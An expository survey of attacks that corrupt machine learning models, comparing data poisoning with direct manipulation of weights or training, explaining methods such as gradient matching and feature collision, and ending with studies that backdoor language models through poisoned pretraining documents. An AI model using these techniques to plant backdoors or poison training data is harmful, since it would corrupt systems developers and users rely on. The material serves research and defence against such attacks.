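# Data poisoning and direct manipulation of machine learning models: how the attacks differ in method, concealment and cost

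## Two ways to corrupt a trained model

Machine learning is a way of building software in which a computer works out a program's behavior from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The result is a model, a mathematical function with a fixed structure and many adjustable numbers. These numbers, called parameters or weights, determine how the model behaves, and training is the process that sets them. Spam filters, road-sign readers and chatbots are all models.

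An attacker can corrupt a model through data poisoning or model-level manipulation. In data poisoning, the attacker can change only the training data, and someone else runs the training. In model-level manipulation, the attacker changes the parameters, the updates to them, or the training procedure. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) makes much the same distinction and separates both attacks from evasion, where the attacker disguises the input and leaves the model unchanged.

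People often say that data poisoners worry about getting caught, while attackers who alter a model directly worry about breaking it. Whether this is true depends on who can inspect the data and the model, and on who trains the model last.

### How training sets the parameters

Write F_θ for a model with parameters θ. The training data consist of S examples, each an input x_i with its correct label z_i. A loss function L measures how far the model's output lies from the label, and training looks for the parameters that make the average loss as small as possible:

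θ* = arg min_θ (1/S) Σ L(F_θ(x_i), z_i)

For neural networks nobody can usually solve this exactly, as Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, point out, so practitioners approach the answer in small steps. At each step they compute the gradient, a list of slopes showing how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly, and they move the parameters a little way in the opposite direction:

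θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

A model with one parameter can illustrate both attacks. Suppose it predicts θ times x, and the only training example is x = 2 with the correct answer 6. With squared error as the loss, training minimizes (2θ − 6)². Starting from θ = 1, the loss is 16 and the slope is −16. A step with learning rate η = 0.1 takes θ to 2.6 and reduces the loss to 0.64, and further steps settle at θ = 3. If an attacker adds a second example with the same input and the wrong answer 2, the average loss is lowest at θ = 2, so training ends there even though the procedure works correctly. An attacker with write access to the model could instead change θ from 3 to 2 directly, without altering the training data.

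Training can be written as θ = A(D), where D is the training data, θ is the resulting parameters, and A is everything about the procedure that turns data into parameters: the loss, the learning rate, the number of steps and the starting values. A poisoner changes D but has no control over A. Model-level manipulation changes θ or A. In the toy model, a poisoner can reach any θ by picking a suitable wrong answer. A real network has millions of parameters or more, and it is hard to determine whether some poisoned dataset would lead training to a particular θ. This report calls that question reachability.

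Much training starts from an existing model. Developers publish checkpoints, which are saved files of a model's parameters, and users download them and fine-tune them by training them further on a smaller dataset of their own. The starting values in a user's A are then the θ that a stranger produced.

### What the attacker wants, and how to measure it

An availability attack aims to make a model perform badly in general. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a filter that scores each word by how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail. The attacker sends spam full of ordinary words. After the filter trains on it, those words start to count as signs of spam, and legitimate mail ends up in the wrong folder. About 100 such messages in a training set of 10,000 would have made the filter useless to most users.

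A targeted attack aims at particular inputs chosen in advance. Nelson and colleagues imagine a contractor who wants a rival's bid never to arrive, and who sends the customer spam containing the rival's company name, products and staff. In their experiments, an attacker who could guess only 30% of the words in the target email still changed the filter's verdict on 60% of the targets, using 300 attack messages. (Their own taxonomy files both attacks under "availability", because there the word covers any blocking of legitimate mail.)

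A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. In the standard example, from Gu and colleagues, a road-sign classifier works normally except that it mistakes a stop sign with a certain sticker for a speed-limit sign. When they put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) argue in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that a backdoor is an attacker's goal and is independent of poisoning, which is one method of achieving it.

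Studies of these attacks often report two measurements. Clean performance is how well the model does on inputs the attacker has not altered. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. For a backdoor, Hong and colleagues count the test inputs carrying the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class.

The clean version of the road-sign network averaged 90.0% accuracy. The backdoored version averaged 89.3% with a yellow square as the trigger, a drop few users would notice. With a picture of a bomb as the trigger, the average was 87.1%, but accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, so a user who checked each class separately might well have become suspicious. Success rates should be compared with a baseline, because an untampered model makes some of the same errors. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight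 Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, put their trigger words into negative film reviews and found that an untampered classifier classified 4.2% of them as positive.

The poison budget is the number or share of training samples the attacker controls, and how much the attacker may alter each one. The share of samples alone can understate the size of an attack. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that when their attack messages made up 2% of the mail, those messages contained between six and seven times as many words as all the original messages together. A larger budget can also have a drawback for the attacker. In the handwritten-digit experiments of Gu and colleagues, raising the share of poisoned images made the backdoor more reliable but made the model perform worse on clean images.

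Some attackers cannot choose labels, or avoid false ones for fear of detection. They can use clean-label poisons, which are samples whose labels look correct to a human inspector. The messages in the spam attack fit this definition because they are spam and are labeled "spam". The poisoned road signs have false labels, so anyone who looks through the data could find a picture of a stop sign labeled "speed limit".

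### Threat models and two tests

A threat model specifies what the attacker can modify, what the attacker knows, and who runs the last training step. Results from different threat models are not comparable, and comparing them has caused a lot of confusion in this field.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, lists six kinds of access an attacker may have: control of the training data, the labels, the model, the source code or the inputs at the time of use, and the ability to send queries. A backdoor planted through data needs two of these, because someone has to poison the training data and someone later has to present the trigger in an input.

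An attacker may know everything about the system (white-box), little or nothing about it (black-box), or something in between. A poisoner who cannot see the victim's model can train a substitute, called a surrogate, to predict how the real one will respond. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) report in *Wild Patterns Reloaded* that most black-box poisoning works this way.

Cinà and colleagues distinguish users who train a model from scratch on data they gathered, users who fine-tune a model they downloaded, and users who send their data to an outside firm and get a finished model back. Users who train for themselves can first screen the dataset and remove suspicious samples, which is called data sanitization. Sanitization doesn't protect users who outsource the training, because the outside firm can add whatever it likes afterwards, so these users can only test the model they get back.

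Most attacks can be classified by what the attacker supplies and who trains the model afterwards. If the attacker supplies samples and somebody else does all the training, the attack is data poisoning. If the attacker supplies parameters, an update or altered training code, it is model-level manipulation, even if the attacker privately used poisoned samples to produce them. What the tampering has to survive also depends on who trains the model afterwards.

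BadNets shows why both questions are necessary. In its main scenario, a user sends a dataset and a network design to a trainer, who sends back parameters. The user checks them on held-out examples and accepts the model if it reaches a set accuracy. The trainer is malicious and may do anything before returning the parameters, including adding samples, changing the learning rate, or setting the parameters by hand. Gu and colleagues mostly added samples. They stamped the trigger onto copies of training images, gave the copies false labels, and trained on the copies along with the original data. Although this attack worked through data, the attacker had access to the model and the user received parameters that nobody trained further, so by the tests it is model-level manipulation.

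The classification matters in practice. In some of the digit experiments, training on the poisoned set did not converge until Gu and colleagues changed the step size and the batch size (the number of examples per step). Only someone who controls training can make those changes, so the success rates in *BadNets* are weak evidence of what a poisoner who slips images into someone else's dataset could achieve with the same images.

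In Gu and colleagues' other scenario, a user downloads a backdoored model that classifies US road signs and retrains its last layers on clean pictures of Swedish ones. Before retraining, a version built to mislabel any sign with the trigger classified only 1.3% of triggered signs correctly. After retraining, the Swedish model classified 61.6% of triggered signs and 74.9% of clean signs correctly, so much of the backdoor's effect was gone. Gu and colleagues then strengthened the backdoor by multiplying the weights that feed the neurons responding to the trigger. With a factor of 20, accuracy after retraining fell to 45.1% on triggered signs and 68.3% on clean ones. This step edited the model's parameters directly and needed no poisoned samples, although Vassilev and colleagues call the paper the first backdoor poisoning attack.

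### Why "weight poisoning" is not data poisoning

Later papers classify BadNets differently. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) lists it as data poisoning, which it contrasts with weight poisoning, while Kurita and colleagues cite it as earlier weight poisoning. "Data poisoning" refers to the training data the attacker uses to corrupt the model, and "weight poisoning" refers to the corrupted weights the victim receives, so reading only one of these papers can give a wrong idea of the other.

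The term "poisoning" was used loosely from the beginning. Spammers' "Bayes poison" was padding meant to get a single message past a filter. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) reviews the attacks of 2004, and most of them, including Graham-Cumming's own, did no more than that. The exception was the attack described in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers* (Stern, Mason and Shepherd, 2004), which added common English words to the spam a filter trained on. This reduced the share of flagged messages that really were spam from 85% to 67%. Attacks on the training of worm detectors followed in 2006, where Vassilev and colleagues start the history of poisoning, and backdoors in neural networks followed in 2017.

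*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* uses "poisoning" narrowly, to mean injecting specially crafted points into the training data. Vassilev and colleagues use it for any attack during the training stage. In this wider usage, the word before "poisoning" names what the attacker corrupts, and several of the possible targets are not data.

In weight poisoning, as Kurita and colleagues define it, the attacker publishes a checkpoint with tampered parameters, which the victim then fine-tunes on clean data. The term "model poisoning" comes mostly from federated learning, where many participants train on their own machines and send only their updates to a server. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018) distinguishes it from data poisoning because participants never share their data with the server. Hong and colleagues add "code poisoning", in which the attacker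 rewrites the training algorithm so that it produces a backdoored model from a clean dataset.

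## How poisoned training samples are crafted

A data poisoner has to choose samples now that will have the right effect later, in a training run that someone else carries out. Researchers write this as a bilevel problem, which means that one optimization problem sits inside another. With D_c for the clean training data and D_p for the poisoned samples, the attacker looks for

min over D_p of L_adv(θ*), where θ* = arg min_θ L_train(D_c ∪ D_p; θ)

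The inner problem, on the right, is the victim's ordinary training, and the outer problem is the attacker's. L_adv, the adversarial loss, is low when the trained model does what the attacker wants. In a targeted attack, it is the loss on the target input x_t, computed with the attacker's label z_adv in place of the correct one. In an availability attack, the attacker instead makes the loss on new data as high as possible. The poison budget restricts the choice of D_p. In clean-label attacks on images, it usually includes a bound, ε, on how much any pixel's value may change on a scale from 0 to 255.

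In the one-parameter model from the previous section, the attacker can solve this exactly. If the poison gives the answer z instead of the correct 6, training settles at θ* = (6 + z)/4, and the attacker only has to solve for z. Neural networks have no such formula. To find out how one pixel of one poisoned image affects the final parameters, the attacker would have to trace its effect through every step of training. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues point out in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) that doing this directly takes terabytes of storage even for a toy network that classifies handwritten digits. The attacker also doesn't know which run to trace, because the victim's software picks the starting parameters and the order of the examples at random.

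Poisoners have therefore replaced the inner problem with easier ones, and each replacement assumes something about the victim.

### Flipped labels and support vector machines

In label flipping, the attacker changes some of the training labels and leaves the inputs alone. This can be done without any calculation. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* that an attacker who wants one specific input misclassified can add that input to the training data with the wrong label, and a network flexible enough to memorize its training data will repeat the error. Other attackers use optimization to choose which labels to flip. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) describes Xiao and Eckert's method, which searches for the flips that most increase a classifier's error.

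Label flipping requires little knowledge of the victim. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) analyzes an attacker who can change labels in the training set and knows what family of models the victim will choose from, but does not know the loss function, the training procedure or the weights. However, a reviewer who looks at a flipped sample can see that the label is wrong.

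An attacker who can also design the input has more to work with, and for one kind of model the inner problem is tractable. A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with a boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training points. If one training point moves slightly, the best boundary also moves slightly, and calculus gives the size of the shift. Battista Biggio, Blaine Nelson and Pavel Laskov built an attack on this in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*. With labels z_k of +1 or −1, they look for the attack point x_c that maximizes

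Σ_k max(0, 1 − z_k f(x_k))

where f is the SVM trained with x_c in its data and the sum runs over a separate validation set. The attack starts with a copy of a real training point under a flipped label. It then computes the direction in which moving the point would raise the validation loss fastest, moves the point a small step that way, updates the SVM, and repeats until the loss stops rising.

The formula for the shift holds only while every training point stays in the same group, whether that is on the margin, on the wrong side of it, or too far away to have any influence. If the attack point itself moves into the last group, the attack stops making progress.

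In the runs that Biggio, Nelson and Laskov show, a classifier trained on 100 images had to tell two handwritten digits apart. Adding a single attack point raised its error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The first iteration of each run is just a random label flip, so comparing it with later iterations shows how much the optimization added. The attack assumes that the attacker knows the learning algorithm and has the victim's training data. The researchers call access to the data generally unrealistic, and suggest that a real attacker could use other data from the same source.

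### Looking two steps ahead

Attempts to do the same for deep networks by tracing dozens or hundreds of training steps failed. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, traced only two. Starting from some parameters θ₀, they compute

θ₁ = θ₀ − α∇L_train(D_c ∪ D_p; θ₀)

θ₂ = θ₁ − α∇L_train(D_c ∪ D_p; θ₁)

and then adjust the pixels of the poisoned images in whatever direction lowers L_adv(θ₂). After many such adjustments, two ordinary training steps on the poisoned data also bring the model closer to the attacker's goal.

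A training run may have 100,000 steps, but Huang and colleagues argue that looking ahead two steps is enough, because the first steps account for most of the gradient and numerical errors build up with each further step. A long look-ahead also fits the poisons to one run. Even with two steps, poisons made on a single network worked only on that network at that moment in its training. Huang and colleagues therefore used 24 networks, each at a different stage of training, averaged the adversarial loss over all of them, and kept restarting networks from new random parameters.

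They tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. They subtly altered pictures of dogs, keeping the correct labels, so that a network trained on them would label a particular bird as a dog. For each of ten birds, they trained six victim networks from scratch. With 1% of the training set poisoned, the attack succeeded 72% of the time on ResNet20, a common type of image network, and between 40% and 90% of the time across all the networks and class pairs they tried. No earlier clean-label attack had worked on deep networks trained from scratch. However, the attacker had the clean training set, and in most of the tests the surrogates had the same design and training settings as the victim.

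### Feature collision

An older method calculates the poisoned samples without modeling the training process. The last layer of an image classifier is usually a linear classifier, and the layers before it turn the image into a list of numbers called features. Many users download a network, freeze these earlier layers, and train only the last one on their own pictures. An attacker who has the same network can compute the features of any image in advance.

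Shafahi and colleagues start with a base image b from the class they want the model to output, and compute a poison p:

p = arg min_x ‖f(x) − f(x_t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here f(x) stands for the features of x. The first term moves the poison's features toward those of the target, the second keeps its pixels close to the base image, and β sets the balance between them. If the base is a dog and the target a fish, the result looks like a dog, so a human labels it "dog", but its features at the last layer are almost identical to those of the fish. Training moves the decision boundary until the poison falls on the dog side, and the fish usually ends up on that side too.

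Shafahi and colleagues tested this attack on a classifier for dogs and fish with 1,800 clean training images, adding one poisoned image each time. It worked for all 1,099 targets, and average accuracy on other images fell by only 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. They caution that a perfect success rate is not generally possible. In this test, the last layer had more trainable weights (2,048) than training examples (1,801), so it could fit every example exactly, including the poisoned one.

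When the victim retrains all the layers, the features change too. In experiments by Shafahi and colleagues, the early layers adapted until the poison's features were back among those of its own class, and the decision boundary barely moved. They brought the success rate back up to as much as 60% by blending a faint copy of the target into each of about 50 poisons, but their network was already trained. When Huang and colleagues tried feature collision on networks trained from scratch, it never succeeded.

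Feature collision also fails if the victim uses a different feature extractor from the attacker's. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) addresses this with the Convex Polytope attack, which computes features with several networks and surrounds the target with poisons in feature space instead of matching one poison's features to the target's. If a linear classifier puts all the poisons in one class, it must put everything between them in that class too. But the calculation stops as soon as the target is just inside the region between the poisons, where a small change in the features can push it out again.

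Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, put the target at the center. With k poisons p_j and several feature extractors f_i, they minimize

Σ_i ‖f_i(x_t) − (1/k) Σ_j f_i(p_j)‖² / ‖f_i(x_t)‖²

so that the average of the poisons' features matches the target's features in every network. To check that the centering was what helped, they also ran the attack with nine sets of unequal weights in place of 1/k. The more unequal the weights, the worse the attack generally did. In one set of tests, five poisons among 500 fine-tuning images succeeded 42.5% of the time, and ten poisons 57.75%.

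### Gradient matching

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) starts from an attack that inserts the target image into the training data with the wrong label, which a clean-label poisoner cannot do. The attack works because the mislabeled target contributes a gradient at each training step, and following that gradient lowers the adversarial loss. Other images could have the same effect if their gradients pointed in the same direction.

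The attacker takes P training images x_i that already have the label z_adv and adds a small change Δ_i to each. The gradient to imitate is that of the mislabeled target,

g_t = ∇_θ L(F_θ(x_t), z_adv)

and the poisons together produce

g_p = Σ_i ∇_θ L(F_θ(x_i + Δ_i), z_adv)

The size of gradients varies enormously over the course of training, so matching them exactly at every stage is hopeless. Geiping and colleagues match only the direction, by minimizing

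B(Δ) = 1 − (g_t · g_p) / (‖g_t‖ ‖g_p‖)

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two gradients. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions, so B ranges from 0 to 2. After each adjustment, the attack limits every pixel change to ε.

Geiping and colleagues prove that if the two gradients stay aligned throughout training, and the victim's steps are small enough, then each step that reduces the training loss also reduces the adversarial loss. The assumption of alignment throughout training is the weak point, because the attack aligns the gradients only at one set of parameters, those of a fully trained clean model. To support the assumption, they measured the average alignment during training. It stayed positive for the whole run in a network trained on poisoned data but turned negative in a clean network.

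The attacker needs to know the victim's network design, but not the starting parameters, the order of the examples or the full training set. The attack can be weakened by data augmentation, which most people who train image models use. It randomly shifts, crops and flips the images during training. On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images poisoned and ε = 16, the attack always succeeded against victims who did not augment their data, but only 32.5% of the time against those who did. When the attacker applied similar random changes while crafting the poisons, success against augmenting victims rose to 91.25%.

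The method needs only one trained network and computes gradients only for the poisoned images, which made it feasible on ImageNet, a dataset of more than a million images. When 0.05% of ImageNet was poisoned, with no pixel changed by more than 8 out of 255, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch gave the target the attacker's label 80% of the time. Geiping and colleagues report that poisoning ImageNet takes under four hours on one graphics processor, and estimate that MetaPoison would have taken over 500 days.

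### Tracing the whole training run

Engstrom and colleagues have found a way to compute exact gradients through a full training run of a deep network. The attacks of 2020 were designed on the assumption that this was impossible. The new algorithm saves the state of training at a few points and recomputes the states in between as needed, so storage grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. It works for models with billions of parameters over thousands of training steps.

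Exact gradients for a standard training routine were often infinite, which made them useless as a guide to changing the data. Engstrom and colleagues therefore adjusted the routine, for example by moving one type of layer and scaling down the network's output, until small changes in the data had steady effects on the result. They then used the gradients for an availability attack on CIFAR-10 that cut accuracy from 92% to 78%. The best earlier attack had cut it only to 91%.

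Poisoning a small part of the data can therefore do much more general damage to a deep network than the older results suggested. But the attack assumes that the attacker knows the victim's training set and learning algorithm. The attacker also cannot adjust the victim's training routine, so if that routine is standard, the attacker would have to craft the poisons on an adjusted copy and hope that they still worked on the original.

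### Backdoor poisons

An attacker can make simple backdoor poisons, like those in BadNets, without solving an optimization problem or having a copy of the victim's model. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) uses a small white square as the trigger and poisons 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images, picked at random from outside the attacker's chosen class.

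Backdoor attacks are easier than targeted attacks without a trigger because the attacker can alter inputs both during training and when the model is used. Every poisoned sample contains the same pattern and has the same label, so the model learns to associate the two through ordinary training. The attacker later adds the pattern to any input they want the model to misclassify. In a targeted attack without a trigger, the attacker cannot alter the target image and has to change how the model classifies it by altering other images in the training data.

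Attackers use optimization to craft poisoned samples when they want to avoid false labels or a visible trigger. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum et al., 2020) describes two such attacks. The clean-label backdoor adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the attacker's target class. It first alters each image to make it hard to classify, so that the model is more likely to rely on the trigger. The hidden-trigger backdoor uses feature collision to create poisons whose features nearly match those of images with the trigger, but the trigger itself never appears in the training data.

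### Surrogates and transfer

For all these attacks except simple backdoors and label flips, the attacker needs a model to compute the poisoned samples. An attacker without the victim's model uses a surrogate and depends on transfer, meaning that poisons made for one model also work on another. Even an attacker who knows the victim's exact design relies on transfer if the victim trains from scratch, because new random starting parameters lead to a different network.

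Poisons made on one network design vary in how well they work on others. Huang and colleagues found that poisons made on ResNet20 worked more than 70% of the time on two other designs, including VGG13, but poisons made on VGG13 did much worse on ResNet20. Geiping and colleagues made poisons on ResNet-18 that succeeded 45% of the time on new ResNet-18 networks, 36% on MobileNet-V2 and 8% on VGG11.

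Attackers can improve these odds by using several surrogates. With two networks of each of the three designs, Geiping and colleagues raised the success rate on VGG11 to 35% and kept the other two at 49% and 38%. This approach helps an attacker who can guess which designs the victim might use. The result is little evidence of how well it works against other designs, because all three victims' designs were among the surrogates.

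The attack's success also depends on the surrogates' training data. Aghakhani and colleagues usually trained their surrogates on the same images as the victim's feature extractor. When they used entirely different images from the same dataset, the success rate fell to 20–25%, and centering the target gave hardly any advantage over Convex Polytope.

Both teams tested their attacks in a real black-box setting, Google's Cloud AutoML, which trains a model on uploaded data without disclosing how. MetaPoison succeeded more than 15% of the time with 0.5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned. Geiping and colleagues uploaded a poisoned ImageNet with a looser limit on pixel changes (ε = 32) and trained five models for a single target. All five models ranked the attacker's label among the five most likely answers, but only one ranked it first.

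### How much success depends on the test

By 2020 many papers reported high success rates, but they used different networks, datasets and limits on the poisons. Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced four attacks in roughly their original settings and then changed one condition at a time. Each result comes from 100 trials with randomly chosen targets.

| Attack | Original setup | Standard training with augmentation | Pixel changes of at most 8 | Network design unknown to attacker |
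|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 51% | 7% | 4% |
| Convex Polytope | 88% | 12% | 80% | 16% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 1% | 10% | 86% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 11% | 59% | 2% |

The clean-label backdoor shows no drop in the last column because its original test already used a victim model with a different design. "Standard training" here means stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for image classifiers. The original tests of feature collision and Convex Polytope did not use it.

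The third column shows that some "clean-label" poisons were not clean. The original feature collision attack had no firm limit on pixel changes, and one of its poisoned cats was unrecognizable as a cat. When Schwarzschild and colleagues limited the changes to a level people would probably miss, the attack mostly failed. It also mostly failed when the target differed slightly from the picture the attacker had used. Flipping the target image left to right cut the success rate to 7%, which is a problem for an attacker trying to hide a real car or face from a camera. Aghakhani and colleagues partly solved this for their own attack by aiming at the average features of five photographs of the same car from different angles. Their attack then worked on 49.56% of photographs from angles the attacker had not used.

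The share of training data that is poisoned is a poor measure of an attacker's resources. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the share at 1% and varied the size of the training set. With 5 poisons among 500 images, Convex Polytope always succeeded and the clean-label backdoor succeeded about 6% of the time. With 500 poisons among 50,000 images, Convex Polytope's success rate fell to 26% and the backdoor's rose to 92%. Which attack ranks first in a paper can therefore depend on the dataset size it uses.

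They then compared six attacks under common rules, changing each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255. When the victim used a frozen feature extractor that the attacker also had, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 85% of the time on CIFAR-10, Convex Polytope 33% and feature collision 22%. On network designs the attacker had not seen, none of them exceeded 10%. When the victim trained from scratch with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, gradient matching succeeded 26% of the time and every other attack less than 3%. On TinyImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, Bullseye Polytope reached 44% from scratch and gradient matching 32%, though with only 25 trials the gap may be due to chance.

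These attacks are still standard. *SAGE* (2026) tests its proposed method for removing poisons from training data against feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching. Gradient matching remains a serious attack on image classifiers trained from scratch, while feature collision now serves mostly as a weak baseline.

### Why some targets are harder to poison

Even under fixed conditions, success rates can differ widely between targets, which an average doesn't show. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used gradient matching to try to get each of 100 CIFAR-10 pictures of planes misclassified as each of the nine other classes. The attacker knew the training data, the network design and the training scheme, and poisoned 1% of the training images. The average success rate was 78.94%. The attack worked in all eight trials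 for 58.67% of the 900 combinations of picture and class, and in fewer than 40% of trials for 17.44% of them.

Xu and colleagues suspected that images that are easy to classify are hard to poison. To measure ease, they trained 100 clean networks for 40 epochs each (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and recorded how often the networks classified each test image correctly over all epochs. They then selected the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring images in each of the ten classes. For each image, they ran eight attacks for each of the nine wrong labels, or 72,000 attacks in total. For planes, the attacks succeeded 47.28% of the time on the high-scoring images and 93.83% on the low-scoring ones.

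The finished model's confidence in classifying an image does not predict how easily that image can be attacked. In one comparison, the attack succeeded on 46.8% of a group of plane images that the networks had nearly always classified correctly. It succeeded on 90.5% of another group, whose classifications had been less stable during training, even though the finished model was at least 98% confident about every image in that group.

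Some of the gap in success rate between low-scoring and high-scoring images may not be due to poisoning. A clean model already gets many low-scoring images wrong. In 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of image and wrong label, it already gave the label the attacker wanted. Xu and colleagues excluded these combinations when they compared labels, because they would count as successes without any attack. If the comparison of low-scoring and high-scoring images still includes them, they inflate the success rate on the low-scoring ones.

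Some images are much harder to target than others, even when more of the training data is poisoned. In one test on ten hard images, raising the poisoned share from 1% to 5% increased the success rate only from 63.8% to 72.5%, while attacks on ten easy images succeeded 70% of the time with 0.1% poisoned. Success also depends on the attack. When the victim trained only the last layer, feature collision succeeded 1.2% of the time on the hard images and 28.4% on the easy ones, compared with 49.8% and 94.7% for Bullseye Polytope.

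The same image can also be easy to push into one class and hard to push into another. To predict this, Xu and colleagues take a clean model with parameters θ, compute the gradient g_t of the mislabeled target, and find the smallest step that changes the model's answer:

δ = min{η > 0 : the model with parameters θ − ηg_t gives x_t the label z_adv}

A larger δ should make an attack harder, and it usually did. For ships, the wrong label with the lowest success rate (67%) had an average δ of 0.119, and the one with the highest (93%) had 0.085. For horses the order was reversed, with a δ of 0.106 where success was 69% and 0.137 where it was 87%.

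These scores are much better at identifying extreme cases than at ranking ordinary ones. Among 200 randomly chosen planes, the correlation between the ease score and attack success was only −0.144 for gradient matching, though it was −0.511 for Bullseye Polytope. The pattern did not hold on TinyImageNet, where in one test gradient matching succeeded on 65.6% of the images predicted to be hardest to poison and 25% of those predicted to be easiest. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the small number of training images, 500 per class, which left the networks undertrained and their predictions unstable from one epoch to the next.

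## Poisoning the training data of language models

Language models learn from text split into tokens, units about the size of a short word. Attackers seldom poison this text using the optimization common in image poisoning. Small changes to pixels can go unnoticed, but a changed word is visible and may alter the meaning of a sentence. Most published attacks on language models also aim for simple backdoors, which don't require optimization in image models either. Attackers therefore usually write the poisoned documents themselves or have another language model write them. One exception, mentioned in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), is work by Bouaziz and others, who used gradients to craft text that taught a model responses that never appeared in its training data.

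Writing poisoned documents also requires little knowledge of the target model. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) assume an attacker who doesn't know the model's design or how it splits text into tokens, and can't choose when the model sees the poison during training.

### Pretraining and the stages after it

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. The pretrained model can continue a passage but is not very useful as an assistant, so developers then train it on examples of instructions paired with good answers. This step is called supervised fine-tuning.

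Preference training follows, using pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Some developers train a separate reward model to predict which answer people prefer, and then adjust the language model to score well on it, often with an algorithm called PPO. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. For a prompt x with a better answer y⁺ and a worse answer y⁻, it maximizes

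log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, π₀ is the same probability before preference training began, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one, and a larger β keeps the model closer to where it started. The formula contains only prompts from the preference data, so training can only indirectly change the model's response to a trigger absent from those prompts.

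Agents are models that carry out tasks by running commands or using other software. They are often trained further with reinforcement learning, in which a program checks whether each attempt at a task worked.

Anyone can put text on the web, so pretraining data is the easiest for an attacker to reach. Zhang and colleagues argue that poisoning the later training stages is more powerful but less practical, because developers often check that data by hand, which nobody can do for the trillions of tokens used in pretraining. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) are less sure that the later stages are safe, since developers often get instructions and preferences from third parties they cannot fully verify.

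### Poisoning a fixed share of the pretraining data

Zhang and colleagues were the first to test whether the effects of poisoned pretraining data persist through the training that turns a model into a chatbot. They pretrained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then ran supervised fine-tuning and DPO on clean data. Three backdoors made the model produce gibberish, repeat its prompt (which may contain a company's private instructions), or comply with harmful requests. A fourth attack had no trigger and trained the model to favor one product over another or to assert a false claim. The poisoned text imitated chats in the formats of five public models, all different from the format used later in fine-tuning.

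Three of the four attacks survived the later training. Models with the gibberish backdoor produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts containing the trigger and were otherwise indistinguishable from clean models. The harmful-request backdoor had no measurable effect on safety after the later training, although the trigger still made many answers incoherent. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the share of poison, the gibberish backdoor still clearly worked at 0.001%, or a million tokens.

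All the models in the study were trained on the same amount of text, so the results can't show whether the number of poisoned tokens or their share of the text mattered. Developers usually train larger models on more data, so if an attacker needs to poison a fixed share, the attack takes more work as models grow.

### A near-constant number of documents

Souly and colleagues separated the two by increasing the training data along with model size. They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most from a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice that amount. For each of these eight setups, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the data. They trained each combination three times, producing 72 models.

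The backdoor was again meant to make the model produce gibberish. Each poisoned document began as normal text and continued with the trigger and random tokens. Souly and colleagues measured success by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when text is improbable, and they treated an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase was above 200 at every model size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it. The backdoor also appeared at similar points in training across model sizes, after similar numbers of poisoned documents.

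Souly and colleagues found the same pattern for a backdoor that switches the output from English to German. They resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the share of poisoned data between 0.1% and 5%. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had trained on. Packing many of them into one batch made each less effective, perhaps because fewer training steps then included poisoned data.

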